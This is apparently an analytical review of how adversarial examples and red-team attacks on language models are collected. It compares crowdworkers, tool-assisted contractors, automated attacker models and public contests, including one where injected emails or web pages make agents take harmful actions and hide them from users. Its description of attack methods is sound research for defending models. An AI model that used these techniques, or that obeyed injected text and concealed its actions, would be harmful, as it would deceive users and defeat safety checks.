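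In the last round, contractors started from a continuation with an injury and edited it with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. Clicking on a word opened a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. This is close to what TextFooler does, except that a person chose the replacements, could also rewrite the text by hand, and had to judge whether the injury was still there.

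Other contractors labelled all the examples. The last column is the number of examples multiplied by the share with a real injury, which estimates how many were true failures of the classifier.

| Source | Training examples | Share of adversarial data | Contained an injury | True failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors writing freely | 1,492 | 8% | 46% | about 690 |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 66% | 21% | about 2,600 |
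| Contractors with the tool | 4,904 | 26% | 62% | about 3,000 |

GPT-3 supplied two thirds of the examples, but people with the tool supplied the largest share of the true failures. The share of true failures among the paraphrases was low partly because labellers found no injury in more than half of the human-written originals. Selection also lowered it, because a classifier is more likely to accept a paraphrase that has lost the injury. If harmless originals gave only harmless paraphrases, fewer than half of the paraphrases of true failures were true failures. The paraphrases were still cheap to produce, and the harmless ones were correctly labelled before they entered the training data, so they didn't add label noise.

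### Minutes to find a new failure

To measure the effect of each source, Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers. The first used only the original data, and each later one added the next source in the table. All four trained on the same number of examples, with adversarial texts replacing ordinary ones. Contractors then used the tool to attack all four, without knowing which one they were attacking on a given day.

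Finding a new failure took longer with each added source of training data, from an average of 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 for the one trained on all the sources. In a smaller test without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the second figure is uncertain and could be anywhere from 31 to 67. Each later classifier also made fewer mistakes on the examples that contractors had used to fool the earlier ones. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, which suggests that they exploited old weaknesses that training had not removed.

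The design can't show which source helped most, because the paraphrases were always added to the human texts they imitated, and the tool's examples were added to both. The obvious comparison would have been a classifier trained on 12,514 new human texts instead of the paraphrases, but at 20 minutes or more per failure, those texts would have taken a very long time to produce.

By the same figures, the tool cut the time to find each failure by about a third against the original classifier and by about 40% against the final one. An earlier version of the paper reported a tenfold speedup, based on an informal experiment.

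Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold so strictly that each classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. In a test on 100,033 continuations of ordinary stories, the original classifier missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury, and the three adversarially trained classifiers each missed two or three. Adversarial training did no visible harm on these stories, but the original classifier missed so few injuries that even a large improvement would not have shown up.

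### Clear failures and borderline ones

Counting failures gives each one equal weight, but many of those the contractors found were borderline. In one example, a text message about snow is a prearranged signal that someone has been wounded. Two labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial test examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, they had no "unsure" option in this test, so they recorded some doubtful cases as injuries.

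The contractors had good reason to write such texts, because they had to lower the classifier's score while keeping an injury in the story, and the most direct way to do that was to make the injury less obvious. Much the same happened with the film reviewers who changed a review's sentiment. One researcher rated ten failures of each classifier without knowing which classifier each came from, and found the failures of the better-trained classifiers somewhat less serious. Training may have removed the worst failures, or contractors may have had to write more borderline texts to succeed.

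A member of the research team attacked the classifier with the tool for about an hour and produced a story in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The classifier accepted it, so clear failures did exist, and the contractors mostly hadn't found them. The 26 minutes therefore measure how long these contractors needed to find the kind of failure they tended to write. A different attacker might be slower but find worse failures.

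Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model as the attacker. They had no program that could determine whether a sentence contained an injury, and they reasoned that if the attacker could judge this better than the classifier, they could use it to build a better classifier. They instead rewarded the attacker for texts on which two classifiers, trained on somewhat different data, disagreed. Often the mistaken classifier had only flagged a harmless text, and the attacker's texts were too similar to each other. The team soon abandoned the approach and took no careful measurements. Checking labels is less of a problem for a developer who is defending a small classifier and can use larger models to do it, as Kazoom and colleagues later did for inference examples.

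### The later verdict

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, 2026), Buck Shlegeris, one of the paper's authors, says the project went "kind of surprisingly badly". The training made the classifier only somewhat more robust. The team first presented the work as more successful than it was, and later published an apology with a more cautious account. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez whether the paper had helped with constitutional classifiers, the filters Anthropic later built for its chat models, and learned that it had little or no influence on them.

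The team also came to suspect that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of a contractor's attack, such as the odd wording that the tool tends to produce. It may have become more likely to flag those texts without getting any better at identifying injuries. The time needed without the tool doubled, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the training data also contained texts that contractors had written by hand, so the classifier could have learned to recognise their writing habits too.

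The team updated the target classifier only once during each round of human attacks, and many contractors found a simple tactic and kept using it. Retraining more often might have helped, as it did in the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues.

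## Language models and crowdworkers attacking dialogue assistants

Researchers who train models to attack chat assistants have trouble judging whether an attack worked and getting varied attacks, the same two problems that led Redwood Research to drop its attacker model. Both problems also arise with crowdworkers. They disagree about which attacks worked, and some of them reuse one trick for as long as it works.

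Most of the comparisons below date from 2022 to 2024 and used chatbots that were much easier to provoke than current assistants. The success rates are therefore mainly of historical interest now, but the reasons one source did better than the other are probably less outdated.

### Two collections of human attacks

For *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook AI Research asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to make it say something offensive. Each conversation had 14 turns. The worker judged every reply immediately, and at least three other people labelled each message afterwards. The team collected 5,784 conversations with about 79,000 messages. Raters found about 40% of the messages offensive, and bots had written a third of those. Workers used hate speech and offensive remarks without swear words more often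 than personal attacks or profanity.

Workers' success at eliciting offensive replies varied with the bot and with the instructions. BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot, gave offensive replies 29% of the time, and about 10% of the time when a filter replaced offensive messages with a change of subject. When Xu and colleagues told workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing, the bots' replies became more offensive and the workers' messages less offensive. Workers improved with practice, and those who came back for more tasks had done better on their first task than those who didn't.

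A filter trained partly on these conversations scored 80.8 F1 at detecting offensive messages in test conversations from the same collection, compared with 61.5 for the best filter trained without them. BlenderBot gave acceptable replies in 94.4% of adversarial test cases with this filter and 55% with no filter. As with AdversarialQA, the training and test attacks came from the same project, so the gain against new attackers might be smaller.

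A year later, Anthropic published a much larger collection, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). It contains 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker wrote a short plan, then chatted with an assistant for about four turns. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

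The choices between replies trained a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is. Ganguli and colleagues used it to build two of the four kinds of assistant that workers attacked:

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt;
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful;
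- a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for replies that the preference model scored highly.

Each kind of model came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Workers didn't know which model they were attacking.

The 14 examples did not make the plain model harder to attack. Rejection sampling gave the most protection, though partly because the assistants that used it avoided answering. Among models trained by reinforcement learning, larger ones were harder to attack, but size made little difference for the other types.

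That last finding appears in the preference model's scores, which the reinforcement-learning models had been trained to maximise, but the workers' ratings show no clear trend with size. The evidence that human attacks helped is firmer for rejection sampling, which did well on both measures. However, no group of assistants learned from machine-written attacks for comparison.

Reviewers sorted 1,000 of the attacks by topic. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying and cheating. The last kind succeeded more often than the others, perhaps because it was subtler. None of the workers tried to misuse the models' ability to write code. Anthropic's staff also found successful kinds of attack that the workers had missed.

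Workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, but reviewers often disagreed. Agreement between the attacker and three reviewers was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted whether crowdworkers could judge a reply about chemistry or weapons, since a confident answer may be useless to someone who tries to follow it.

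### Piece rates and templates

Most of the workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. The quickest way to earn more was to finish more sets, so some workers wrote a template that asked for an insult describing a certain group and beginning with a certain letter. They could then produce many attacks by changing the group and the letter, with little thought about whether any of them was useful.

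About 50 workers supplied roughly 80% of the attacks, so the collection contains fewer independent ideas than its size suggests. However, Ganguli and colleagues found that their main results held when they allowed for differences between workers.

Paying workers for successful attacks would discourage templates that don't work, but it would encourage workers to repeat one that does, as many of Redwood's contractors did. A developer who wants varied attacks from people can pay for variety or limit how much each person contributes.

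### Four ways to get questions from a model

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* describes four methods for generating attacks without human writers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and the attacker was the same model with a different prompt. A smaller Gopher model estimated the probability r that each reply was offensive. It was trained on human-labelled conversations from Xu and colleagues, so the setup still relied on human work.

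The simplest method is zero-shot prompting, which gives the attacker an instruction but no examples. The DeepMind team wrote the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had Gopher continue the list. They collected 500,000 different questions, and the chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

Few-shot sampling adds five of these questions to the prompt as examples. The program picks each question with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the judge's score for the reply and T controls how strongly the choice favours successful questions. With T at 0.1, a question scoring 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.1. The attacker then writes more questions like the successful ones, and choosing the examples at random each time keeps some variety.

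For the third method, supervised training, the team trained Gopher on the zero-shot questions that had worked, using only one pass so that it wouldn't memorise them.

The last method starts from this trained attacker and continues with reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a question, the chatbot replies, and the attacker receives

reward = −log(1 − r)

The reward is 0.7 when the judge gives a probability of 50%, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so the attacker gains a lot by turning a probable success into a near-certain one. An output without a question mark gets a reward of −3.

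Left alone, an attacker trained like this may end up asking one question over and over. The team therefore added a penalty for drifting from the model that training started with:

loss = α × drift penalty + (1 − α) × reward loss

Training minimizes this loss. The reward loss falls as the attacker gets more reward. The drift penalty compares the probabilities that the trained attacker (p) and the starting model (q) give to each possible next word, and adds up p × log(p/q) over those words. For example, if the starting model gives two words a 50% chance each, the penalty is zero when the attacker does the same and about 0.37 when it gives them 90% and 10%. The weight α sets how much drift matters compared with reward, so a lower α lets the attacker drift further from the starting model.

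The table compares questions from the four methods with questions people wrote. Self-BLEU measures repetition by counting the short word sequences a question shares with others from the same source. Higher scores mean more repetition.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
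| Supervised training | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate but made the questions much less varied. At 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", typically to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Training on these questions would mostly fix one fault.

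### How the human questions compared

The human questions were 2,598 conversation openers from the collection by Xu and colleagues. They succeeded more often and were more varied than the supervised attacker's questions. They also succeeded more often than the zero-shot and few-shot questions, but were more repetitive. Compared with the questions from reinforcement learning at α = 0.4, they succeeded slightly less often and were slightly more varied.

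The team also tried few-shot sampling with a smaller attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Gopher, and a very low T, which made it copy almost only the most successful questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 13.4% of the model's questions, a slightly higher rate than for questions written by people. The model's questions were also more varied than people's, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7.

The comparison was unfair to the crowdworkers, though. They had written their questions for other, smaller chatbots and never saw the one being tested, while three of the four machine methods learned from its replies. The comparison also used only the first message of each human conversation, although Xu and colleagues had found that workers did better as a conversation went on.

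The questions themselves also differed. More than a third of the human ones were offensive, compared with a fifth or less of those from the large attacker. Nearly three quarters of the offensive replies to human questions followed an offensive question. For zero-shot questions, more than four fifths followed a harmless one. People mostly showed that the chatbot could be provoked, and the zero-shot attacker mostly found harmless questions that it answered badly. Someone who wants to protect ordinary users may care more about the second kind of failure. (The small attacker's best result depended on offensive questions about as much as people's did, at 36%.)

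The lower success rates are somewhat uncertain because, when only a few replies in a hundred are offensive, even a small share of false alarms from the judge matters. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, false alarms would make up about half of the 18,444 zero-shot failures. The DeepMind team accepts that a flawed judge may be useful only for finding candidates that people then check.

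Some failures can be detected without a judge of this kind. The team searched the replies to the same 500,000 questions for runs of 13 words copied from Gopher's training data and found 1,709 replies that contained them. It then changed one line of the prompt to ask for questions about phone numbers, and 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number. Some were real numbers that the chatbot gave out as its own. The team reports that a new prompt usually took a few minutes to write, whereas directing crowdworkers to a new kind of failure requires new instructions and another round of pay.

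### Why reward leads to repetition

Suppose an attacker can ask two questions, one with an average reward of 2.3 and the other with 2.2. Asking each half the time gives an average of 2.25, while always asking the first gives 2.3. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the attacker to drop the second question, although a developer would want to know about both. The drift penalty slows this down, but it compares the attacker only with the starting model. It ignores what the attacker has already asked, so it penalizes the thousandth repetition no more than the first.

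Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, changed the reward itself. Their attacker tries to maximise

harmfulness − β × drift + λ × randomness + novelty

The randomness term rewards the attacker for choosing words unpredictably. Two novelty terms lower the total reward when a new prompt resembles earlier ones. One measures shared word sequences, as Self-BLEU does. The other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so a reworded question still counts as a repeat.

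In a simplified example, the attacker's reward is a prompt's harmfulness minus its similarity to earlier prompts. A prompt with a harmfulness of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.8. After many repetitions, its similarity is close to 1 and its reward falls to about −0.1. A less harmful prompt, with a harmfulness of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2, now gets a higher reward, so the attacker switches to it.

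With the novelty terms, the prompts were more varied than those of earlier reinforcement-learning attackers and succeeded at least as often. Simpler remedies were less effective. Raising the drift penalty made the prompts more varied but less successful, as it had in the DeepMind experiment. Rewarding randomness alone, or sampling words more randomly, helped only a little.

Hong and colleagues also attacked a version of LLaMA 2 that Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies. Their attacker, a tiny model with 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts that drew replies the judge rated as toxic. But the judge seems to have misclassified several of the published replies. In one, the assistant politely explains that the user can't become a doctor because the user is a language model. The judge gave this reply a 94% chance of being toxic, though it is confused rather than abusive.

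The same judge scored a small human trial in which 16 people, drawn from the researchers and their colleagues, made 100 attempts in five-minute sessions. None of the replies scored above 50%. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign of how strong automated attacks are, but the difference in the number of attempts may explain it just as well. Similar automated runs in the study produced about 40,000 prompts. If the automated run here did too, its attacker succeeded about once in 200 attempts, and people with the same success rate would have had a 61% chance of failing all 100 times.

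### Goals first, then attacks

A novelty reward can push an attacker away from its earlier attacks, but it doesn't give the attacker a specific goal. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI therefore first collected many different goals, such as getting advice on a particular crime, and then trained an attacker to reach the goal it was given.

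The goals for attacks on safety rules came from about 5,000 requests that human attackers had written for Anthropic. A language model turned each request into a goal and a yes-or-no test of whether a reply met it. The original requests were too weak to work on GPT-4 Turbo, the target, but they covered many kinds of harm.

In training, the attacker made five attempts at each goal and could see its earlier ones. Its reward was a product:

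reward = success × closeness to an example × novelty × brevity

The parts are multiplied, so a very good score on one can't make up for a very poor score on another. An attack with 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty gets 0.09 from those two parts, while one with 0.6 for both gets 0.36. The closeness term applies only to the first attempt, and the novelty term only to later ones. Success was the average of the goal's own test and a score from OpenAI's general moderation filter.

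Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks with different goals often followed the same pattern, such as a request for a satirical article. An ordinary embedding represents these attacks as different because their subjects differ. For one version of the attacker, they therefore removed the part of the embedding that represented the goal and measured novelty on the rest, which mostly reflects style.

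The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal. The moderation filter determined what counted as a success. A variety score near 0 means the attacks were almost identical.

| Attacker | Success per attempt | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity method of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
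| Goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals, several attempts, novelty of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The new methods kept most of the success and recovered much of the variety. The results for the curiosity method are uncertain because its success rate varied enormously across three training runs. Its attacks also looked more alike to a human reader than the score indicates.

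The attackers did worse when judged by each goal's own test. Those that made several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time, and the one trained on single attempts succeeded 15% of the time. They had learned to set off the moderation filter and mostly ignored the goals they were given. Much of the wide range of harms that people had supplied was lost in training.

The method worked better on prompt injection, where no general filter applies and the goal's own test was the only measure of success. Trained attackers succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker, and their attacks were nearly as varied. A narrow test that a program can apply seems to keep attacks valid, much as checkable answers did for machine-written questions.

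The study had no group of human attackers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes automated and human attacks as complementary. Automated methods produce attacks in bulk but tend to repeat known strategies or try new ones that don't work. Outside experts contribute knowledge of particular fields, languages and regions.

### Prompts that no person would write

Some programs attack a model using its internal calculations. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) calculated how small changes to a prompt would affect the safety score of the reply, then changed the prompt to lower the score. This requires full access to the model, which a developer has but most attackers don't.

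The researchers compared 200 prompts from each method with 200 offensive openers from the collection by Xu and colleagues. The target was a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA. A separate, larger model judged the replies without seeing the prompts, and only distinct prompts counted as successes.

| Source of prompts | Unsafe replies | Unsafe replies, safer model | Self-BLEU (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
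| Basic gradient method | 12% | 20% | 0.24 |
| Gradient method with a reward for realistic text | 62% | not tested | 0.08 |
| Gradient method scored on the reply alone | 57% | 3% | 0.04 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12% | 0% | 0.35 |
| People | 4% | 1% | 0.01 |

The human prompts were the most varied and the least successful on the original model. They were again old opening messages written for other chatbots, while the gradient methods adjusted every prompt to this target. The gap in success therefore reflects differences in access and adaptation more than differences in skill.

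Two of the researchers rated the coherence of the successful prompts from 1 to 5. Prompts from the gradient methods averaged between 1.4 and 2.9, with run-together words and odd mixtures of English and German. The reinforcement learning prompts scored 5 but were very repetitive. Doubling their number from 200 to 400 raised the number of distinct successes only from 22 to 24, according to a judge that saw both prompt and reply. A developer who pays to check each prompt would have paid for 200 more checks to gain two distinct successes.

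Wichers and colleagues also trained the target on 224 successful gradient prompts. When they attacked it again, the success rate of the method that was scored only on replies fell from 57% to 10%. They didn't test whether the target also resisted human attacks better.

In this period, the case for training chat assistants on machine-written attacks rested on how often the attacks succeeded and how varied they were. None of these four studies of attacker models trained one copy of an assistant on human-written attacks and another on machine-written ones, then had new people attack both.

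### Attacker models in 2025 and 2026

Automated attackers have become more general. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tests attackers on kinds of goals they were not trained on. The best attacker trained against the small model Qwen3-8B succeeded 37.8% of the time, compared with 20.9% for a baseline without this training. Its attacks used role play and detailed instructions, unlike Gopher's one-line questions. Developers now also train such attackers, including GPT-Red, to use against their own assistants.

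Novelty rewards remain difficult to use. In the same work, adding one sometimes produced an attacker whose attacks were both more successful and more varied, but it also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and left very poor attackers. A developer may have to train several attackers and discard the failures, which raises the cost of each usable one.

The choice of attacker matters in a way it didn't in 2022, when a raw language model would write almost anything. *AutoRed* (2025) compares three attacker models, each starting from the same 50,000 texts. Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 4,512 attacks that passed a quality check, and the much bigger Mistral-Large produced 1,944. Llama3-8B-Instruct produced none, probably because its safety training was stronger. Beutel and colleagues had already used a model without safety training so that it wouldn't refuse to write attacks. The most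 capable model available therefore isn't always usable as an attacker, at least for people outside the company that made it.

Measures of variety have changed less. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which has a model rewrite attacks from the viewpoint of different imagined people, reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of rounds with at least one success. Its main measure of variety is still 1 minus Self-BLEU, chosen to match earlier work. By that measure, two attacks that use the same trick in different words count as varied, and the crowdworkers' fill-in-the-blank insults count as repetitive even when they concern different groups. A high score therefore doesn't remove the need to read a sample of the attacks.

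## Records from public attack platforms

The human trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to reliably catch attacks that rarely work. Public platforms collect hundreds of thousands of attempts, so researchers can measure success rates well below 1%. The attackers also have weeks to learn from their failures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation recommends such contests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* because real attackers keep adapting, unlike a fixed set of test attacks.

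Researchers have more control in a small experiment than on an open platform. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven hired experts spent 144 hours on 2,894 attacks, 386 of which worked on at least one model. On an open platform, nobody knows how long participants spend thinking between attempts, and the effects of their choices can be mistaken for properties of the model or the method.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025), by Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, describes a contest in which teams emailed a simulated assistant to make it send a message that its user hadn't requested. In the main phase, 292 teams made 370,724 attempts, and 0.8% worked. The success rate per attempt can misrepresent a defence's strength because teams reuse winning emails. If a team needs 500 tries to beat one defence and then beats a second at once with the same email, the success rates are 0.2% and 100%, though the defences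 may be equally strong. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report the share of teams that beat a defence among those that tried. On the last level, 60% got past one detector and 17% got past all the defences combined. This measure removes the distortion from reused attacks, but it may leave out teams that didn't try because they expected to fail.

### Typing and scripts on Crucible

Crucible is a free platform run by the AI security company Dreadnode. In most of its challenges, the user has to make a language model reveal a hidden string of text. Software verifies each solution, so judging errors like those in the studies of chat assistants are much less likely. Users can type attacks into a chat window or send them from a program, for which Dreadnode supplies sample code.

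Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. About 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. Half of the users made 18 attempts or fewer, while one made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total.

Mulla and colleagues had to infer who was using a script. They divided each user's attempts on a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. They labeled a session automated if it had over 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. A classifier trained on these labels then flagged suspicious sessions among the rest, mainly by their number of attempts, their timing and the variety of network addresses. The researchers used Claude 3.7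 and GPT-4o to check the flagged sessions, and counted a session as automated if either model classified it that way.

This process labelled 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated. The two models disagreed a good deal. Claude flagged 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagged 881. Mulla and colleagues accept that some of the sessions labelled automated probably came from people typing at a steady pace.

To compare success, they paired each user with each challenge that the user had tried.

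| How the user worked on the challenge | Pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With scripts only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |

Together, the last two rows give the main result, a 69.5% success rate with any automation. (The paper describes automation as the choice of 5.2% of users, but that figure is the share of pairs.)

### What the gap could mean

The choice of challenge explains little of the difference in success rates between scripts and manual attempts. In the paper's results for each challenge, scripts had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30. Weighting the manual results to match the challenges where people used scripts still leaves a gap of about 21 points, or about 17 without two challenges that nobody solved by hand.

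Counting mixed work as automated lowered the automated rate from 76.9% to 69.5%, so it doesn't explain the high rate either. It does make credit hard to assign, because someone might find a promising idea by hand and then write a script to try variations, or might write a script that fails and later type the answer. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human ideas with automated search, but mixed work did worse than scripts alone in their data. People may have turned to scripts after failing by hand, which would make mixed work look worse than it is.

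Persistence is a more serious problem. The session labelling rules depend on the number of attempts, so a script that succeeds on its fifth try counts as manual. Visitors who type three attempts and leave also lower the manual success rate, whereas anyone who writes a script has already decided to put in some work.

Manual sessions averaged 8 attempts. Mulla and colleagues give an average of 472.5 for automated sessions, which can't be right, since the 868 automated sessions would then contain nearly twice as many attempts as the whole dataset. Subtracting the manual attempts from the total leaves at most about 72 per automated session. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 15% in 8 attempts and 77% in 72. Real attempts aren't independent, and people came back for further sessions, but the calculation shows that extra attempts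 alone could produce a gap this large.

People who write scripts may be better attackers who would also have solved more challenges by hand. Comparing each user's scripted and manual work would help separate skill from method, and assigning methods at random would help more, but the paper reports neither.

The speed comparison has a similar weakness. Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues report that manual solving was about five times as fast, though these medians imply nearly eight. As they point out, users seldom write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes, so nearly all the quick solutions are manual. The measured time also includes any breaks between a user's first attempt and the solution, some of which may have been spent writing the script. Results vary by challenge. Manual solvers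 were 6.7 times as fast on one, while on another the paper reports that scripts were twice as fast, even though its table lists no manual solutions for that challenge.

All seven of the paper's authors work at Dreadnode, a company in this field with an interest in showing that automated attacks work better. The paper has good evidence that people who used scripts solved more challenges, but much weaker evidence that the others would have gained as much by switching. Most of the targets were models that are now very old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral.

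### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Crucible mixes human and automated attacks. Gray Swan, another AI security company, runs contests that come closer to a purely human source. In late 2025 it held the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

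In each of the 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of text that an agent would read during ordinary work, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. The attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action, and in most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to hide the action from the user. A program usually checked the action, and a language model usually scored the reply.

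Attackers saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, so a comparison with another source of attacks has to use the same denominator for both. An attack that worked but wasn't submitted counts as a failure.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues left four pilot scenarios out of these results. Newer models have since replaced both models.

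To limit the effects of participants choosing their own targets, the organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant a random default. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks didn't clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers. Participants could still switch models and scenarios whenever they liked, which makes small differences between models unreliable but is unlikely to explain a 17-fold difference. The rates overstate the danger in ordinary use, because attackers could read the whole preceding conversation and knew the exact action required, and the organisers had asked developers to turn off their extra filters.

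It is less certain how much of each attack was a person's own work. In mid-2025, Gray Swan's general rules banned scripts and bots and required participants to write their attacks by hand. But the rules of its *Proving Ground* challenge allow AI tools to help write an attack as long as a person sends it. According to Croft in *Agent Red-Teaming*, one contestant in a contest earlier in 2025 had Claude write the long text of an attack. "Human" data from these contests may therefore include machine-written wording, even when a person chose the idea and made every attempt.

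### A steady yield from a few people

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found no sign that attackers were running out of attacks that worked. For a developer collecting examples, this means later attempts were about as likely to succeed as earlier ones.

The count of successes could have kept rising at the same pace even as new ideas became scarce, because the organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario. A version with one changed word counted as a new success. Several of the curves steepened between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective approach and people then reused it. In a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical ones, all from one person, that had worked in 21 scenarios and on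 nine models. Checking whether new ideas became scarce would require a curve of distinct ideas, which is much harder to draw because someone has to decide when two attacks share an idea.

The successes also came from few people. The 50 most active participants, about a ninth of all participants, accounted for roughly 88% of attempts and 88% of successes. They averaged about 150 successes each, compared with two or three for each of the others. Dziemian and colleagues attribute this to a small number of skilled participants. But if the same 50 people led both counts, their success rate per attempt was about average and they contributed more mainly by trying more, though they may have picked harder targets.

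Anthropic's collection of human attacks also came largely from a small group of writers. A model trained on either set could learn the habits of about 50 people rather than how to resist attacks in general. Nie and colleagues guarded against this in their inference data by reserving some writers for the test set. It would be easy to split platform records the same way if they identify who wrote each attack.

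The incentives probably affect who these 50 people are. The page for Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* contest offered the top ten participants fast-tracked job interviews at the company and at the UK institute. This attracts people who want to work in security. They may resemble real attackers more than crowdworkers do, but they are unlikely to find the failures that ordinary users meet by accident. Some government-backed exercises recruit more broadly. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes one that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people, though they too chose to take part.

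### Who gets the attacks

Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights, while the two government institutes received the full dataset. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on the Qwen model, all of which had failed on every closed model. Dziemian writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026) that developers can use their share to train defences, and that Gray Swan holds back the rest for future tests.

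Under this arrangement, a developer with a robust model gets few examples. Opus 4.5 faced some 12,000 attempts, of which only about 60 (0.5%) succeeded. But these may be more useful than successful attacks on less robust models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their sample of successful attacks on every model, the 44 that had broken Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Opus.

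Part of that difference may arise because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on an easy model for use on a harder one, so some of the attacks on Opus may have come from earlier successes on other models. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. Even for the Claude and GPT models, where repeats worked at least half the time, some recorded successes depended partly on chance. A developer could rerun each attack several times before adding it to the training data, which would cost little compared with finding a new one.

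Held-back attacks may not provide an independent test. If one person's 63 near-copies are split between training and test data, a model can score well by recognising the template. Later contests offer a better check, with new attackers and a model that has already trained on the old attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the arena in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a relaunch in October with $300,000 in prizes. A copy of the arena later served as a test for the attacker model GPT-Red. The scenarios and models change between rounds, though, so a lower success rate in a later contest wouldn't by itself show that training on the earlier attacks had worked.

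## People and automated search on the same defended agents

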